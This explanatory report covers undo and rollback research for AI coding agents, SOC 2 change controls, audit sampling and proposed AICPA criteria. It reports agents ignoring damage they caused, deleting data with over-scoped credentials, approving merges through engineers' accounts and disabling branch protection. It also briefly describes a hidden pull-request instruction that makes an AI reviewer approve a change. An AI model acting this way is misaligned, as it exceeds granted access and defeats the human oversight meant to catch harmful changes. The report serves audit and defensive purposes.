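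Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, are safer if they are held back until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that queues an agent's emails until then. It released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. The result depends on someone correctly labelling the action as irreversible.

Agents also create outside effects by retrying. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the agent sees an error and may charge the customer again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations in 12 workflows. Of the runs an agent could complete normally, it completed only 46.7% correctly after a confirmation was lost. Simple retrying caused duplicates in 53.3% of trials.

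An idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service detect a repeated request, raised success on subscription renewals from 40% to 100%. The key prevented duplicates only where the service supported it. The main experiment used two small open models, so these rates may not apply to current coding agents, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between competence and recovery in commercial models.

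### Should an agent reverse its own change?

Before an agent can undo damage, it has to notice it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In the reports that showed how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In those that showed whether the user could recover, 40% of users had permanently lost at least some data or suffered another irreversible harm. Public reports probably overrepresent serious cases.

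Better information helps an agent undo its changes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lists every file a command changed and lets the agent return to an earlier snapshot. They gave Claude Code 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, and it undid the damage in eight. In one of the other three, a deployment script deleted the source folder. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for normal behaviour. The file system held the changes until the user accepted them, so the user could still reject the deletion.

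Undo also helps agents finish their work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return both its files and its working memory to an earlier point, which raised its success on 82 engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restoring only the memory lowered success to 43.9%, below the rate with no undo, perhaps because the memory no longer matched the files. The system can't undo changes outside the agent's working folder.

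*STRATUS*, by Chen and colleagues, describes a system in which one agent repairs a simulated cloud service and a separate agent undoes the repair if the service gets worse. With GPT-4o, the system fixed 9 of 13 failures, compared with 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it had a single attempt. The undo agent reverses a list of recorded actions, starting with the most recent, without using judgement. The design assumes that nobody else changes the system in the meantime, which is rarely true where many agents work at once.

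Other results are evidence against leaving the decision to the agent. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that agents operating a computer through its screen lacked both the tendency and the ability to recover unaided. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that recovered only partly from an error completed about as few tasks as those that didn't recover. In *SREGym* (2026), agents' repairs to simulated services worked 68–89% of the time after a correct diagnosis, but only 22–62% after a wrong one. An agent that has misunderstood its own change is likely to start from a wrong diagnosis.

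Letting agents undo anything in a disposable environment is reasonable. In production, an agent should be able to request a reversal but not carry one out. The tool in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) works this way. The agent can give it only a reason, and the request itself changes nothing. The deployment service can then redeploy the previous build or turn off a flag without waiting for a person, because both procedures are known in advance. A person should decide whether to carry out any reversal that overwrites data.

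LaunchDarkly, which sells feature flags, is more cautious with alerts from production. Its *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes agents that investigate an alert, check the proposed fix and open a pull request for the engineer on call.

### A rollback needs a record and a test

A rollback replaces the version that customers use, so it can also do harm. It may reopen a security hole that the newer version had closed, or start a build that can't read the current data. The audit trail should record what triggered the rollback, who or what authorised it, both versions, the time, and the result of the check afterwards. For an automatic rollback, it should record the error-rate threshold and the measured rate as the trigger.

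A company can authorise redeploying the previous build in advance, as a standard change, because the steps are the same each time. The rollback then isn't delayed by waiting for fresh approval. Restoring a database differs each time, so each restore needs its own approval.

A documented undo can fail in conditions that its author didn't consider. Waghmare and Sufi tested the usual command for undoing a commit in Git. It worked after an ordinary commit, but after a commit that completed a merge, it lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. A company should rehearse its rollback with realistic data, and do so again when the system changes.

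### Can fast reversal replace approval?

paddo argues that reversal now matters more than review, because more changes reach production without anyone having read them. There is a good case for this. Reviewers miss faults and can't keep up with agents, while a canary release measures what a change actually does. If a fault reaches 1% of requests for 35 minutes and then disappears, it may cost less than having people read every change.

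The argument holds for a change to a label's colour and for much ordinary product code behind a feature flag. It assumes that someone will notice the fault quickly and that reversing the change will remove the harm.

Turning off an agent's change does not undo the effects it has already had. If a change charges customers twice, the company can turn it off within minutes but still has to find and refund every duplicate charge. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit authorisation for actions that nobody can compensate for.

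An agent's change can corrupt data without causing any errors that would prompt a rollback. If a change rounds sales tax wrongly, for example, every request succeeds and the error rate stays the same. The company may not find out until the end of the quarter, when customers have already filed returns with the wrong figures. A daily comparison of invoice totals with an independent calculation would catch the mistake sooner, but someone has to think of it before the release.

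A change that discloses confidential data can go undetected by automated checks, and rolling it back doesn't reverse the disclosure. Suppose a fault in the new accountant role shows one customer's invoices to another customer's accountant. The canary check doesn't flag these requests because they succeed. Even if someone notices the fault after 35 minutes, the 1% release has by then answered about 2,100 requests, and turning the role off can't undo any disclosures already made. Only a check before the release, by a person or a good test, could have prevented them.

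Reversing a change is also a weak protection against fraud. A developer who redirects payments to a private account will take care not to raise the error rate, and restoring the old code doesn't return the money.

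## What does SOC 2 require of agent-made changes, and what will an auditor test?

SOC 2 has no separate rules for coding agents. An auditor judges their changes mainly against CC8.1, a criterion in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). To meet its objectives, a company must authorise, design, develop or acquire, configure, document, test, approve and implement changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. The AICPA revised the accompanying guidance in 2022 without changing the criterion, and has since proposed new criteria. According to Accenture's *SOC 2*, CC8.1 is in scope for nearly all SOC 2 audits.

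CC8.1 covers changes to infrastructure and data, so it applies to a command that deletes a storage volume or a script that rewrites invoice totals, even if nobody opened a pull request.

In a SOC 2 audit, "objectives" are the company's commitments to its customers and its requirements for how the system should work. The commitments can come from contracts, service agreements or public statements. If the invoicing company's website promises that a second engineer reviews every change, the auditor can test the company's controls against that promise, even though CC8.1 doesn't mention a second engineer.

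### Criteria, controls and points of focus

A criterion states an outcome, and a control is something the company does to achieve it, such as requiring a colleague's approval before each merge. Colby (2023), of the audit firm Linford & Company, explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the criteria don't define which controls a company must have. The company chooses its controls, and the auditor judges whether they meet the criterion.

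Under each criterion the AICPA also lists points of focus, which are guidance. For CC8.1, these include authorising a change before it is developed, testing and approving it before it is implemented, and having a process for emergencies. Authorisation is a separate step from approval. For the invoicing company's date fix, the ticket could serve as authorisation and the colleague's review as approval. If an agent fixes a fault unasked, a reviewer can approve the change even though nobody authorised the work. A company that wants agents to make such fixes could authorise a class of work in advance, such as repairing failed tests.

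Segregation of duties is also among the points of focus. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the audit firm Wolf & Company, says the 2022 wording ensures that nobody can approve or test their own work. The firm calls the revised points "new control requirements", but other firms disagree. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) says companies don't have to meet every point, and Colby says the same. The accounting firm Baker Tilly writes that the company and its auditor should determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

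CC8.1 does not prescribe two-person review, and EY's reading matches the AICPA's text on this. An auditor will still want to know what stops one party from releasing a harmful change alone. A point of focus under CC5.1 allows alternative controls where segregation of duties isn't practical.

Agents often write the tests along with the code, which is in tension with the idea that nobody should test their own work. Wolf & Company doesn't say whether a required check counts as independent in that case. A company has a stronger argument that the check is independent if it also includes tests that the agent didn't write and can't change without review.

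### Access, monitoring and recovery

Three access criteria apply to the agent itself. CC6.1 covers restricting access to information, and one of its points of focus is identifying and authenticating "persons, infrastructure, and software" before they get access. An agent is software, so a company that lets one log in as an engineer has an access problem even if every change is sound. CC6.2 requires the company to register and authorise users before issuing credentials, and to remove the credentials when the authorisation ends. CC6.3 requires the company to consider least privilege and segregation of duties when it grants access. The PocketOS token would be hard to defend under CC6.3 because its owners created it to manage web domains, but it could also delete databases.

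EY notes that the 2022 guidance encourages companies to consider system and service accounts as well as employees' accounts. Agent identities fit with system and service accounts, so an auditor might ask for a list of agents' credentials, the person responsible for each, and evidence that someone reviews the list.

The CC7 criteria cover monitoring and incidents. CC7.1 requires procedures to detect configuration changes that introduce vulnerabilities, and CC7.2 requires monitoring for anomalies. The points of focus mention alerts about unauthorised modifications and "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel". An alert when an agent switches off branch protection would help meet both criteria. If an agent damages production, CC7.3 to CC7.5, which cover assessing, responding to and recovering from security incidents, may also apply.

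The rules on recovery depend on the scope of the report. Criterion A1.2 covers backups and A1.3 requires the company to test its recovery procedures, but both belong to the availability category, and Colby notes that only security is mandatory. In a security-only report, recovery testing appears only as a point of focus under CC7.5. A company whose agents could delete customers' data should include availability, because otherwise the auditor may never examine a test restore.

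### What auditors and COSO say about AI

*What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (Schellman, 2023, updated April 2026) says the AICPA has issued no authoritative requirements on AI. Schellman, an audit firm, applies the same principles to AI as to other systems. It assesses the risk, plans its tests accordingly and gathers enough evidence to support its opinion. Baker Tilly says the SOC 2 criteria set outcomes without describing how to implement controls. It expects the AICPA's nonauthoritative guidance on AI to influence how firms apply the criteria. Both firms write mainly about AI inside a company's product, so they don't settle how an auditor should treat an agent that changes the product.

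The AICPA modelled much of its SOC 2 criteria on the internal control framework published by COSO, its joint initiative with four other accounting and auditing bodies. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to AI and leaves ordinary change management to existing guidance. It recommends treating AI output as a claim that needs validation, with human review in proportion to the risk. It also recommends putting prompts and model settings under version control, with approvals and rollback plans, and separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its output.

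The COSO guidance doesn't clearly support replacing a colleague's review with an AI reviewer's. It says that release pipelines should include independent validation steps, "human or automated", for AI-related changes, but the surrounding text is about changes to AI models and their settings and doesn't mention ordinary product code written by an agent. In COSO's example of AI-assisted programming, a human programmer reviews the code, but the same programmer asked for it, so the example doesn't show a second person's review either.

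Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) recommends matching the amount of human review, approval and segregation of duties to the risk of each use, rather than treating COSO's guidance as a prescriptive rulebook.

Some auditors take a stricter position. Sensiba's *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)* describes segregation of duties as ensuring that at least two individuals take part in every code change. UnderDefense, a security company, says in an advertisement for a webinar with the accounting firm Boulay that SOC 2 auditors often expect humans to review code and approve changes. An advertisement is weak evidence of what most auditors do, but the claim is plausible.

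Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same AI approval. Deloitte suggests agreeing early with auditors on what counts as sufficient evidence. For a Type 2 report, the company should do this before the audit period starts, because it can't go back and add human reviews to six months of merges.

### How the auditor tests changes

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, typically six to twelve months according to Accenture. The difference matters for settings that an agent can change in seconds, because a branch rule may be well designed on the day of a Type 1 audit and then be switched off for part of the following month.

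To test a change control for a Type 2 report, an auditor would typically work like this:

1. Obtain the population, which is a list of every production change in the period.
2. Check that the list is complete.
3. Select a sample from it.
4. Compare the evidence for each selected change with the company's stated control.
5. Record any change that doesn't match.

Suppose the auditor selects the change for the invoicing company's purchase-order column. The records show that the tests passed, then Marek approved the same revision, and then it was merged. If the control requires a colleague to approve each tested change before it merges, this change passes.

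The second step is often the hardest with agents. Sathyanarayanan warned auditors about relying on lists from the ticketing system. A list of merged pull requests has a similar gap because it leaves out changes made by direct commands. It's safer to start from the production deployment log and the cloud provider's log, and trace each entry back to its approval.

An auditor can also test branch protection directly. Sathyanarayanan tells auditors to learn each repository's review requirements and to examine who has developer and administrator access. In *The Gatekeeper is leaving* (2026), Stone, Pledger and Heiken of PwC argue that someone should try the prohibited operation on every path that agents use and confirm that the rule stops it, because reading the setting isn't enough. They write about controls over financial reporting, but the method suits code changes too. The auditor could watch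 someone try to merge an unapproved pull request with the agent's credential, then with an administrator's. A refusal shows only that the rule worked at that moment, so the auditor also needs the setting's history.

### Exceptions and qualified opinions

An exception is a tested case in which the control didn't operate as the company described it. In an example from Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details*, a guide from a compliance software vendor, an auditor requests ten user access forms that an executive should have signed and finds signatures on only nine.

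A Type 2 report lists exceptions alongside the tests. One exception doesn't always lead to a qualified opinion, in which the auditor concludes that the controls were effective except in a stated respect. The auditor considers how serious the failure was, what caused it, and whether another control covered the same risk. If the company met the criterion in all material respects, the auditor can still give an unqualified opinion.

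Suppose one change in a sample of 25 has no approval. It corrected a spelling mistake on a help page, passed its tests, and was reviewed by a colleague the next day. An auditor would probably report the exception without qualifying the opinion. If the auditor instead discovers from the missing approval that any agent can turn off branch protection without leaving a record, the auditor can no longer rely as much on the other 24 approvals. A qualified opinion is then much more likely, even though the sample still has only one exception.

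Schellman's *Devops Audit Developers With Access To Production* (2012) lists problems with separation of duties as a common reason for qualified opinions under SSAE 16, an older standard for reports on service companies' controls. The evidence is dated, but Openlane still calls developer access to production one of the most common deficiencies in change management.

COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may need to change for AI systems, with tolerances for several kinds of error instead of a single pass or fail. An AI reviewer could then miss a known share of faults and still operate acceptably. Such tolerances make sense for measuring the reviewer's accuracy, but an auditor can still count a merge that skipped the reviewer as an exception.

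### What a sample can miss

Suppose the invoicing company merges 300 changes a day for 125 working days, and 1% of those 37,500 changes, or 375, bypass the approval process. If the auditor picks 25 changes at random, the chance of finding no exceptions is 0.99 to the power of 25, or about 78%.

The table gives the chance of finding none for other rates and sample sizes.

| Changes that bypassed the process | Sample of 25 | Sample of 60 | Sample of 300 |
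|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 74% |
| 1% | 78% | 55% | 5% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

If a sample of 25 changes contains no bypasses, an auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only bypass rates above about 11%. At this company, 11% would be more than 4,000 changes. Sampling is a reasonable way to learn whether people generally follow a control, but a poor way to find rare failures. An agent can cause a rare but serious failure, such as merging one unapproved change while branch protection is off.

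A computer can check every change against the control, as the study of Bashi did for its merges. Running this test on all 37,500 changes should find all 375 that bypassed the process. The auditor would then examine the test by checking that the list of changes is complete and repeating the comparison for some of them.

If a company runs the test every night, it can investigate each failure the next day and stop the cause from producing hundreds more. It will also have an explanation ready if the auditor selects one of the failures. These are reasons to run the test even though a company might prefer not to know about a problem that a sample of 25 would probably have missed.

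Neither method helps when the records are misleading. If agents approved a quarter of the changes through people's accounts, a sample of 25 would almost certainly include some of those changes, but they would all pass because the records would show that a person had approved them.

### Six situations

Suppose the invoicing company has this control: "An engineer other than the author approves each change before it reaches production." The AICPA has published no authoritative guidance on the cases below, so their treatments are inferences from the criteria and the control's wording.

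| Situation | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| An agent writes the change and a human colleague approves it | No exception |
| An agent approves through a person's account | Passes on the records; an exception once the auditor learns of it |
| An AI reviewer approves in its own name | Exception, unless the company rewrites the control |
| A low-risk change merges automatically | Exception, unless a written control allows it |
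| An agent makes an emergency fix and a person approves it later | No exception if a written emergency procedure allowed it and people followed it |
| An agent runs a direct command with no ticket | Exception, and possibly a security incident |

The first case is straightforward only if the approver didn't direct the agent. If Ines started the session and then approved the change, an auditor may decide that she approved her own work. Having Marek approve it instead avoids this problem.

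When an agent approves a change through Marek's account, the records look sound, but no engineer has given the approval the control requires. The shared login may also fail to meet CC6.1. If management knows about the practice, it should tell the auditor, because otherwise its written assertion about its controls would be misleading.

To count an AI reviewer's approval, the company has to describe it as a separate control and show that it addresses the risk. COSO defined reliance on AI for financial reporting, but the definition is useful here too. Management relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as evidence that a control works, which is clearly the case when an AI reviewer approves changes alone. Management should then keep the prompt, configuration and model version, explain its sampling and record how it resolved exceptions. If a colleague repeats the review independently,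 management isn't relying on the AI and can keep fewer records.

Automatic merging resembles another of COSO's examples, in which an AI system posts accounting entries without review only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and someone samples entries afterwards. A company could design its low-risk merges the same way, with fixed rules for what qualifies, required checks on every change, and human review of a random sample. An auditor would then test whether the automatically merged changes met the rules. Merging low-risk changes this way seems easier to defend than AI approval of important code, because the written control limits the harm an error can do.

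CC8.1's points of focus call for a process for emergency changes that still covers authorisation, testing and approval. Purchase College, part of New York's state university system, has a typical procedure. The person making the change tries to reach a manager first if time allows, and documents it as an emergency change after the incident. The change manager and the change board review the change at their next meeting. An agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency, so the invoicing company's procedure should name the people who can. The auditor may also compare the list of emergency changes with the incident records. An emergency change with no matching incident, or with no later approval, would be an exception.

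The direct command is the most serious case. Ines's agent deletes a storage volume, and the company finds no record of a request, approval or test. If the auditor's list of changes includes the deletion, the auditor will probably report an exception and ask why the agent had the credential. One such command could affect the auditor's opinion more than several missing approvals on minor changes, because it suggests that the access controls failed too.

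### What to write in the control and the system description

Under a control worded "all changes are peer reviewed", every automatic merge is an exception. A control such as "management approves changes as appropriate" has the opposite problem, because it is so loose that no change could breach it. The auditor judges a control's design as well as its operation, and a control that vague gives little assurance.

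The definition of a change comes first. GitLab's *Change Management Policy* includes new features, configuration changes, patches, changes to data structures, and the creation of new access or roles. The invoicing company should also include corrections to stored data and any command run directly on production. It could then write controls like these, which are illustrations and not wording that an auditor has accepted:

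| Subject | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Ordinary changes | An engineer who neither wrote the change nor directed the agent that wrote it approves the final revision before merge, from an account that no agent can use. |
| Low-risk changes | Changes that score 0 under the risk policy merge after the required checks pass. An engineer reviews a random 5% each week. |
| AI approval | The AI reviewer may approve changes to the listed documentation folders. The head of engineering is responsible for the list. |
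| Emergency changes | The on-call engineer may deploy first under an open incident. An engineer who took no part reviews the change by the end of the next working day. |
| Direct commands | Only the on-call engineer may run them, under emergency access. The security lead matches the command log to incident records each week. |
| Changes to the rules | Two administrators approve any change to branch protection or the risk policy, and every administrator receives an alert. |

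Each of these names the person who acts and leaves a record that the auditor can check. If the company changes the wording partway through the audit period, it should date the new version and keep the old one so the auditor can compare each production change with the rule in force at the time. It must also look at its contracts and website, because a rewritten control won't help if the company still promises customers that a second engineer reviews everything.

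The system description needs to be just as plain. ATPI (2025), a travel management company, says in its SOC 2 report that the description should help readers assess the risks of dealing with its system. EY says that the 2022 guidance stresses sufficient detail about commitments, scope and controls, and that referring to descriptions published elsewhere is often not enough. Neither source discusses coding agents, but an agent that writes most of a product's code seems relevant to the product's risks.

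The invoicing company could write: "Coding agents write most changes to the application. They use their own accounts and hold no production credentials. An engineer approves each change, except those to styling and help pages, which merge after automated tests." The company should also say whether an AI reviewer can approve anything, how it handles emergencies, and which outside company supplies the agents. CC9.2 covers the risks from such suppliers.

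If agents sometimes work through engineers' accounts, the system description should say so, even if that looks awkward. Giving the agents their own accounts before the audit period begins is a better solution.

### When the team is too small

Segregation of duties is difficult when a company has one developer, and adding agents doesn't make it easier, because agents directed by the same developer don't count as separate parties. The point of focus under CC5.1 lets such a company use alternative controls, but the company has to design them and show that they work.

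Sensiba lists four ways to keep a second individual involved in code changes:

- software that enforces peer review of each change
- software that enforces approval of each release before deployment
- a full separation between developers and the staff who can release code
- alerts about code changes and deployments, so that someone else can oversee them

Sensiba calls alerts a last resort for small organisations that can't manage the other three. Schellman is more welcoming, and describes a trend towards controls such as monitoring production code for changes, keeping extensive logs and reviewing them at least daily. It adds that alerts must also reach management or an independent security or compliance function, because an alert that goes only to the developer who made the change achieves nothing. Schellman acknowledges the objection that such controls only detect problems, but asks what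 the alternative would be.

WaTech's *Change Management Policy* (2024), which applies to Washington State's agencies, makes a similar allowance. If an agency has too few staff to have different people request and implement a change, one person may do both, but the agency must document compensating controls and someone else must approve the change.

If the invoicing company had only one developer and a founder who can't read code, every deployment, direct command and change to branch protection could send the founder an alert through a service that neither the developer nor the agents can silence. Each week, the founder would match the alerts to tickets, ask about any that don't match, and record the date and the answers. An outside engineer could read a sample of the code each month. The auditor could then pick several weeks and check that the reviews took place, and pick several deployments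 and check that the alerts arrived.

Alerting the founder to each change works for a few changes a day. At 70 a day, the founder will soon stop reading the alerts, so the service should send a daily summary and single out changes to payments, logins and stored data.

Alerts arrive after the change, when customers' data may already have leaked. Even a two-person company can often use Sensiba's second method for its riskiest changes by having the founder approve any release that affects payments or logins. The founder can't judge the code but can ask what the change is for, and the developer can no longer release it without the founder knowing.

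## How much does a SOC 2 report tell a customer about agent-made changes?

A customer can learn from a clean SOC 2 report that the supplier had suitable controls over changes and, if the report is Type 2, that the controls worked during the period it covers. The customer may not learn whether agents wrote the changes or whether a person approved them. The current criteria don't mention coding agents, so whether the report includes these details depends on how management worded its controls and its system description.

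### What a clean report establishes

The auditor's opinion covers both the controls and whether the company describes its system fairly. The auditor aims for reasonable assurance, meaning high confidence but not a guarantee, and usually tests only a sample, so a report can be clean even if some changes bypassed the process.

The auditor assesses whether the controls operated as described, not whether the code is correct. If an agent's change rounds sales tax wrongly and a reviewer approves it without noticing, the approval control has operated as described even though customers get wrong figures.

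A report also goes out of date. Suppose it covers January to June, the auditor issues it in August, and a customer reads it in December. By then the supplier may have handed most of its programming to agents. If its output grew as fast as Anthropic's did in 2026, the report would describe a much smaller workload than the supplier now has. Suppliers often cover such a gap with a "bridge letter", an unaudited statement from management about whether anything important has changed since the period ended.

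A SOC 2 report covers only the system it names, and management can use the carve-out method to exclude outside suppliers' controls. If PocketOS had held a report that carved out its host, Railway, the auditor would not have tested how Railway handled deletions, and customers would probably not have learned that Railway's API erased volumes without requiring confirmation.

### Two suppliers with clean reports

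Suppose a customer is choosing between two suppliers of invoicing software. Both have clean Type 2 reports for the same 125 working days.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a day | 30 | 300 |
| Share written by agents | One in ten | Nearly all |
| Who approves | A colleague approves every change | A person approves 30%, an AI reviewer 10%, and 60% merge after tests alone |
| Changes without a person's approval in the period | None | 26,250 |
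| Control, as printed in the report | "An engineer other than the author approves each change before release." | "Each change meets the approval requirements for its risk level before release." |
| Auditor's test | Inspected 25 changes for a second engineer's approval | Inspected 25 changes for the approvals the risk policy requires |
| Result | No exceptions noted | No exceptions noted |

Both results could be correct. The criteria let each company choose its own controls, and Supplier B documented its rules and followed them. A stricter auditor might object to the design of B's control, but another could reasonably accept it if B also had good tests and reviewed a sample of the automatic merges.

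A customer could easily take B's control to mean that a person approves every change. An internal policy defines the risk levels, and the customer may never see it.

Supplier A isn't necessarily safer than supplier B. A's engineers may approve changes after a glance, while B may have better tests and a faster way to reverse a faulty change. To compare the two, a customer would want to know how often each supplier's changes fail and how quickly it fixes them, but SOC 2 reports rarely include those figures.

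A third supplier's report could list the same control as supplier A's even if its agents submit approvals through engineers' accounts, as Bashi's agents did. If nobody told the auditor, a customer could not learn this from the report.

### What to look for in the report

A customer can start by searching the report for "AI", "agent" and "automated". If none of these terms appears in the passages on software changes, the customer should ask the supplier about agents rather than assume it has none.

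| Part of the report | What to check |
|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | Type 1 or Type 2, the dates covered, and any qualification |
| System description | Whether agents write, approve or release changes, and through whose accounts |
| Controls and tests | Who approves, and whether terms such as "required approvals" depend on a policy the report doesn't reproduce |
| Exceptions | Any that involve approvals, production access or branch protection, even if the opinion is clean |
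| Outside suppliers | Whether management carved out the hosting company or the code platform |
| Other information from management | Claims about AI that the auditor didn't test |

The description deserves the most attention. The AICPA's current description criteria require management to disclose certain serious incidents, including those in which a control failure led to a significant breach of its commitments. If an agent deleted a production database during the period and customers lost service for two days, the description should probably include the incident. In a Type 2 report, management must also describe significant changes to the system and its controls during the period. A move from human to AI approval halfway through seems to qualify.

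### What to ask the supplier

The report will usually leave some of these questions open:

1. Can any agent approve or merge a change through a person's account?
2. What share of changes reached production without a person's approval, and what kinds of change were they?
3. Does any agent hold a credential that can alter or delete customers' live data?
4. Did the auditor's list of changes include commands run directly on production?
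5. How often was branch protection off during the period, and who received an alert?
6. When did the supplier last restore customers' data from a backup, and how long did it take?
7. Which of these answers have changed since the period ended?

A supplier can answer the second question from its records if it checks every merge automatically. If it has never counted, it may give an estimate, which is still useful if the supplier says it is an estimate.

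A large supplier may not answer all seven questions from a small customer. The first and third are the most important, because they cover the weaknesses behind the agent approvals at Bashi and the deletion at PocketOS.

A customer can also ask to see the record of one recent agent-made change, with names and customer data removed. A supplier with a good audit trail should be able to produce one within about a day. A supplier that can't link the approval to the deployed version probably has gaps elsewhere, though one complete record doesn't prove that the process always works.

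Customers who depend heavily on the answers can put them in the contract. For example, the supplier could promise that a person will approve every change to payment code, using an account that agents can't access. SOC 2 reports generally cover the commitments a supplier makes to most of its customers, so an auditor may not test a promise made to only one customer. That customer should ask for its own evidence, such as a quarterly count of exceptions.

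### Doubts about the quality of reports

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work carefully. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, warns that some auditors may not. It describes technology vendors flooding the market with offers of faster and cheaper reports. Accountants who perform these examinations told the magazine that the push for volume could reduce quality and objectivity.

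Those accountants compete with the cheaper firms, so they stand to gain from the warning. But the AICPA was concerned enough to send an alert in May to its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a firm that falls short may have to revise its quality management or have an outside party review its completed engagements. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms that perform SOC 2 work, contact the lead reviewers early, and help them choose which engagements to examine.

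An auditor's arrangement with a vendor of compliance software, which collects evidence from a company's systems, can threaten the auditor's independence if it limits their ability to set the scope and timing of the work, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements ethics risks with tool providers* advises auditors to examine any contract terms that shift professional judgement or access to evidence towards the vendor, or make the auditor financially dependent on it.

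If an auditor gets most of its clients from a vendor that promises each of them a report in two weeks, the auditor has a reason to accept the results of the vendor's software and avoid awkward questions. Those questions are often the important ones when agents make changes. At Bashi, agents approved merges through the technical lead's account, and a tool that checks only whether a second account approved each merge would have passed them. An auditor who asked the lead to demonstrate an approval would have had a good chance of finding this out.

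Compliance software isn't the problem in itself, and an auditor who tests how it works can make good use of it.

Customers can look up an auditor's peer review status and the date of its latest review in an AICPA database, according to Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026). Plante Moran also considers it reasonable to ask for the peer review report, and to ask whether the auditor has a relationship with a tool provider and how it protects its independence.

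A good peer review is helpful but limited evidence. Reviewers examine only some of a firm's engagements, so they may not have looked at the report the customer is reading. Firms generally have a peer review every three years, so the latest one may predate the supplier's use of agents. A customer could also ask whether the auditor found out who operates the accounts that approve changes.

### What the AICPA proposes to change

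In late October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision of the Trust Services Criteria and invited comments until 15 January 2027. According to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, the draft would combine overlapping criteria, remove some that are no longer needed, and add requirements in areas that need more attention. It also contains new points of focus on:

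- AI governance and the monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from
- disclosure of AI-generated output
- management of training data
- risks from automated decision-making

Some of these could apply to coding agents. A developer who hides an instruction in a pull request telling an AI reviewer to approve it is using prompt manipulation. Using a classifier to let a change merge without human involvement is automated decision-making. The points on training data and data poisoning seem more relevant to companies that build or train their own models.

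Umesh's article doesn't mention change management, segregation of duties or agents' accounts, but it is a short news article, and the draft could still change the rules on them. A company that plans its controls around CC8.1 should compare the draft with the current text before the comment period closes, since the reorganisation could move or reword the criterion. A useful comment to the AICPA would propose a point of focus that approvals should come from accounts no agent can use.

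In *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, expects the revised criteria to be designed specifically for SOC 2 reports and SOC 3 reports, which are shorter and open to anyone. KPMG also lists development work and the operation of controls among the uses of AI that auditors and companies need to consider. Coding agents fall under development work, and AI reviewers fall under the operation of controls. KPMG treats whether AI is relevant to a particular examination as a question to work out, so a company shouldn't assume that every use of an agent belongs in its report.

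If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier. For a while, a customer comparing two suppliers may have one report under each version. Each report identifies the criteria the auditor used, and the customer should check these before attributing a difference between the reports to the suppliers.

O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that by 17 November the AICPA was also seeking comments on its description criteria, the rules for what management must include in the system description. This second draft could matter more to customers, because Suppliers A and B can both have clean reports under almost any reasonable set of control criteria, but a disclosure rule could show the difference between them. The most helpful addition would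 be a requirement to state whether agents write, approve or release changes, and which changes no person approves.

According to EY, the AICPA's previous revision, in 2022, updated the guidance on using the description criteria but didn't change the criteria themselves. Amending them would therefore go further. Advice from before late October, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's August 2026 note, predates both drafts.

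### A separate certification for AI agents

The AICPA is also developing a certification specifically for AI with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which it announced in October 2026. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The certification is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

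AIUC, a start-up that plans to insure, audit and certify AI agents, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding (Fortune, 2025). A company that insures agents has a reason to want strict tests, because it pays when the agents fail. It also has a reason to want many companies to pass, because those companies may buy its insurance.

The new offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, the start-up's own standard for agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). AIUC-1 already exists separately, and KPMG (2026) announced in August that its agent platform, aIQ Capture, had earned an early certification after more than 900 technical tests. The tests covered, among other things, false statements by the model, unsafe content, conversations in high-risk fields and prompt injection (malicious instructions in text that the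 agent reads).

These tests examine an agent's behavior in more detail than a SOC 2 auditor normally would. They could also help assess a coding agent, especially one that reads support tickets written by strangers, but they don't show who approved a change. An agent could pass all 900 tests and still run under an engineer's login, with permission to approve its own changes.

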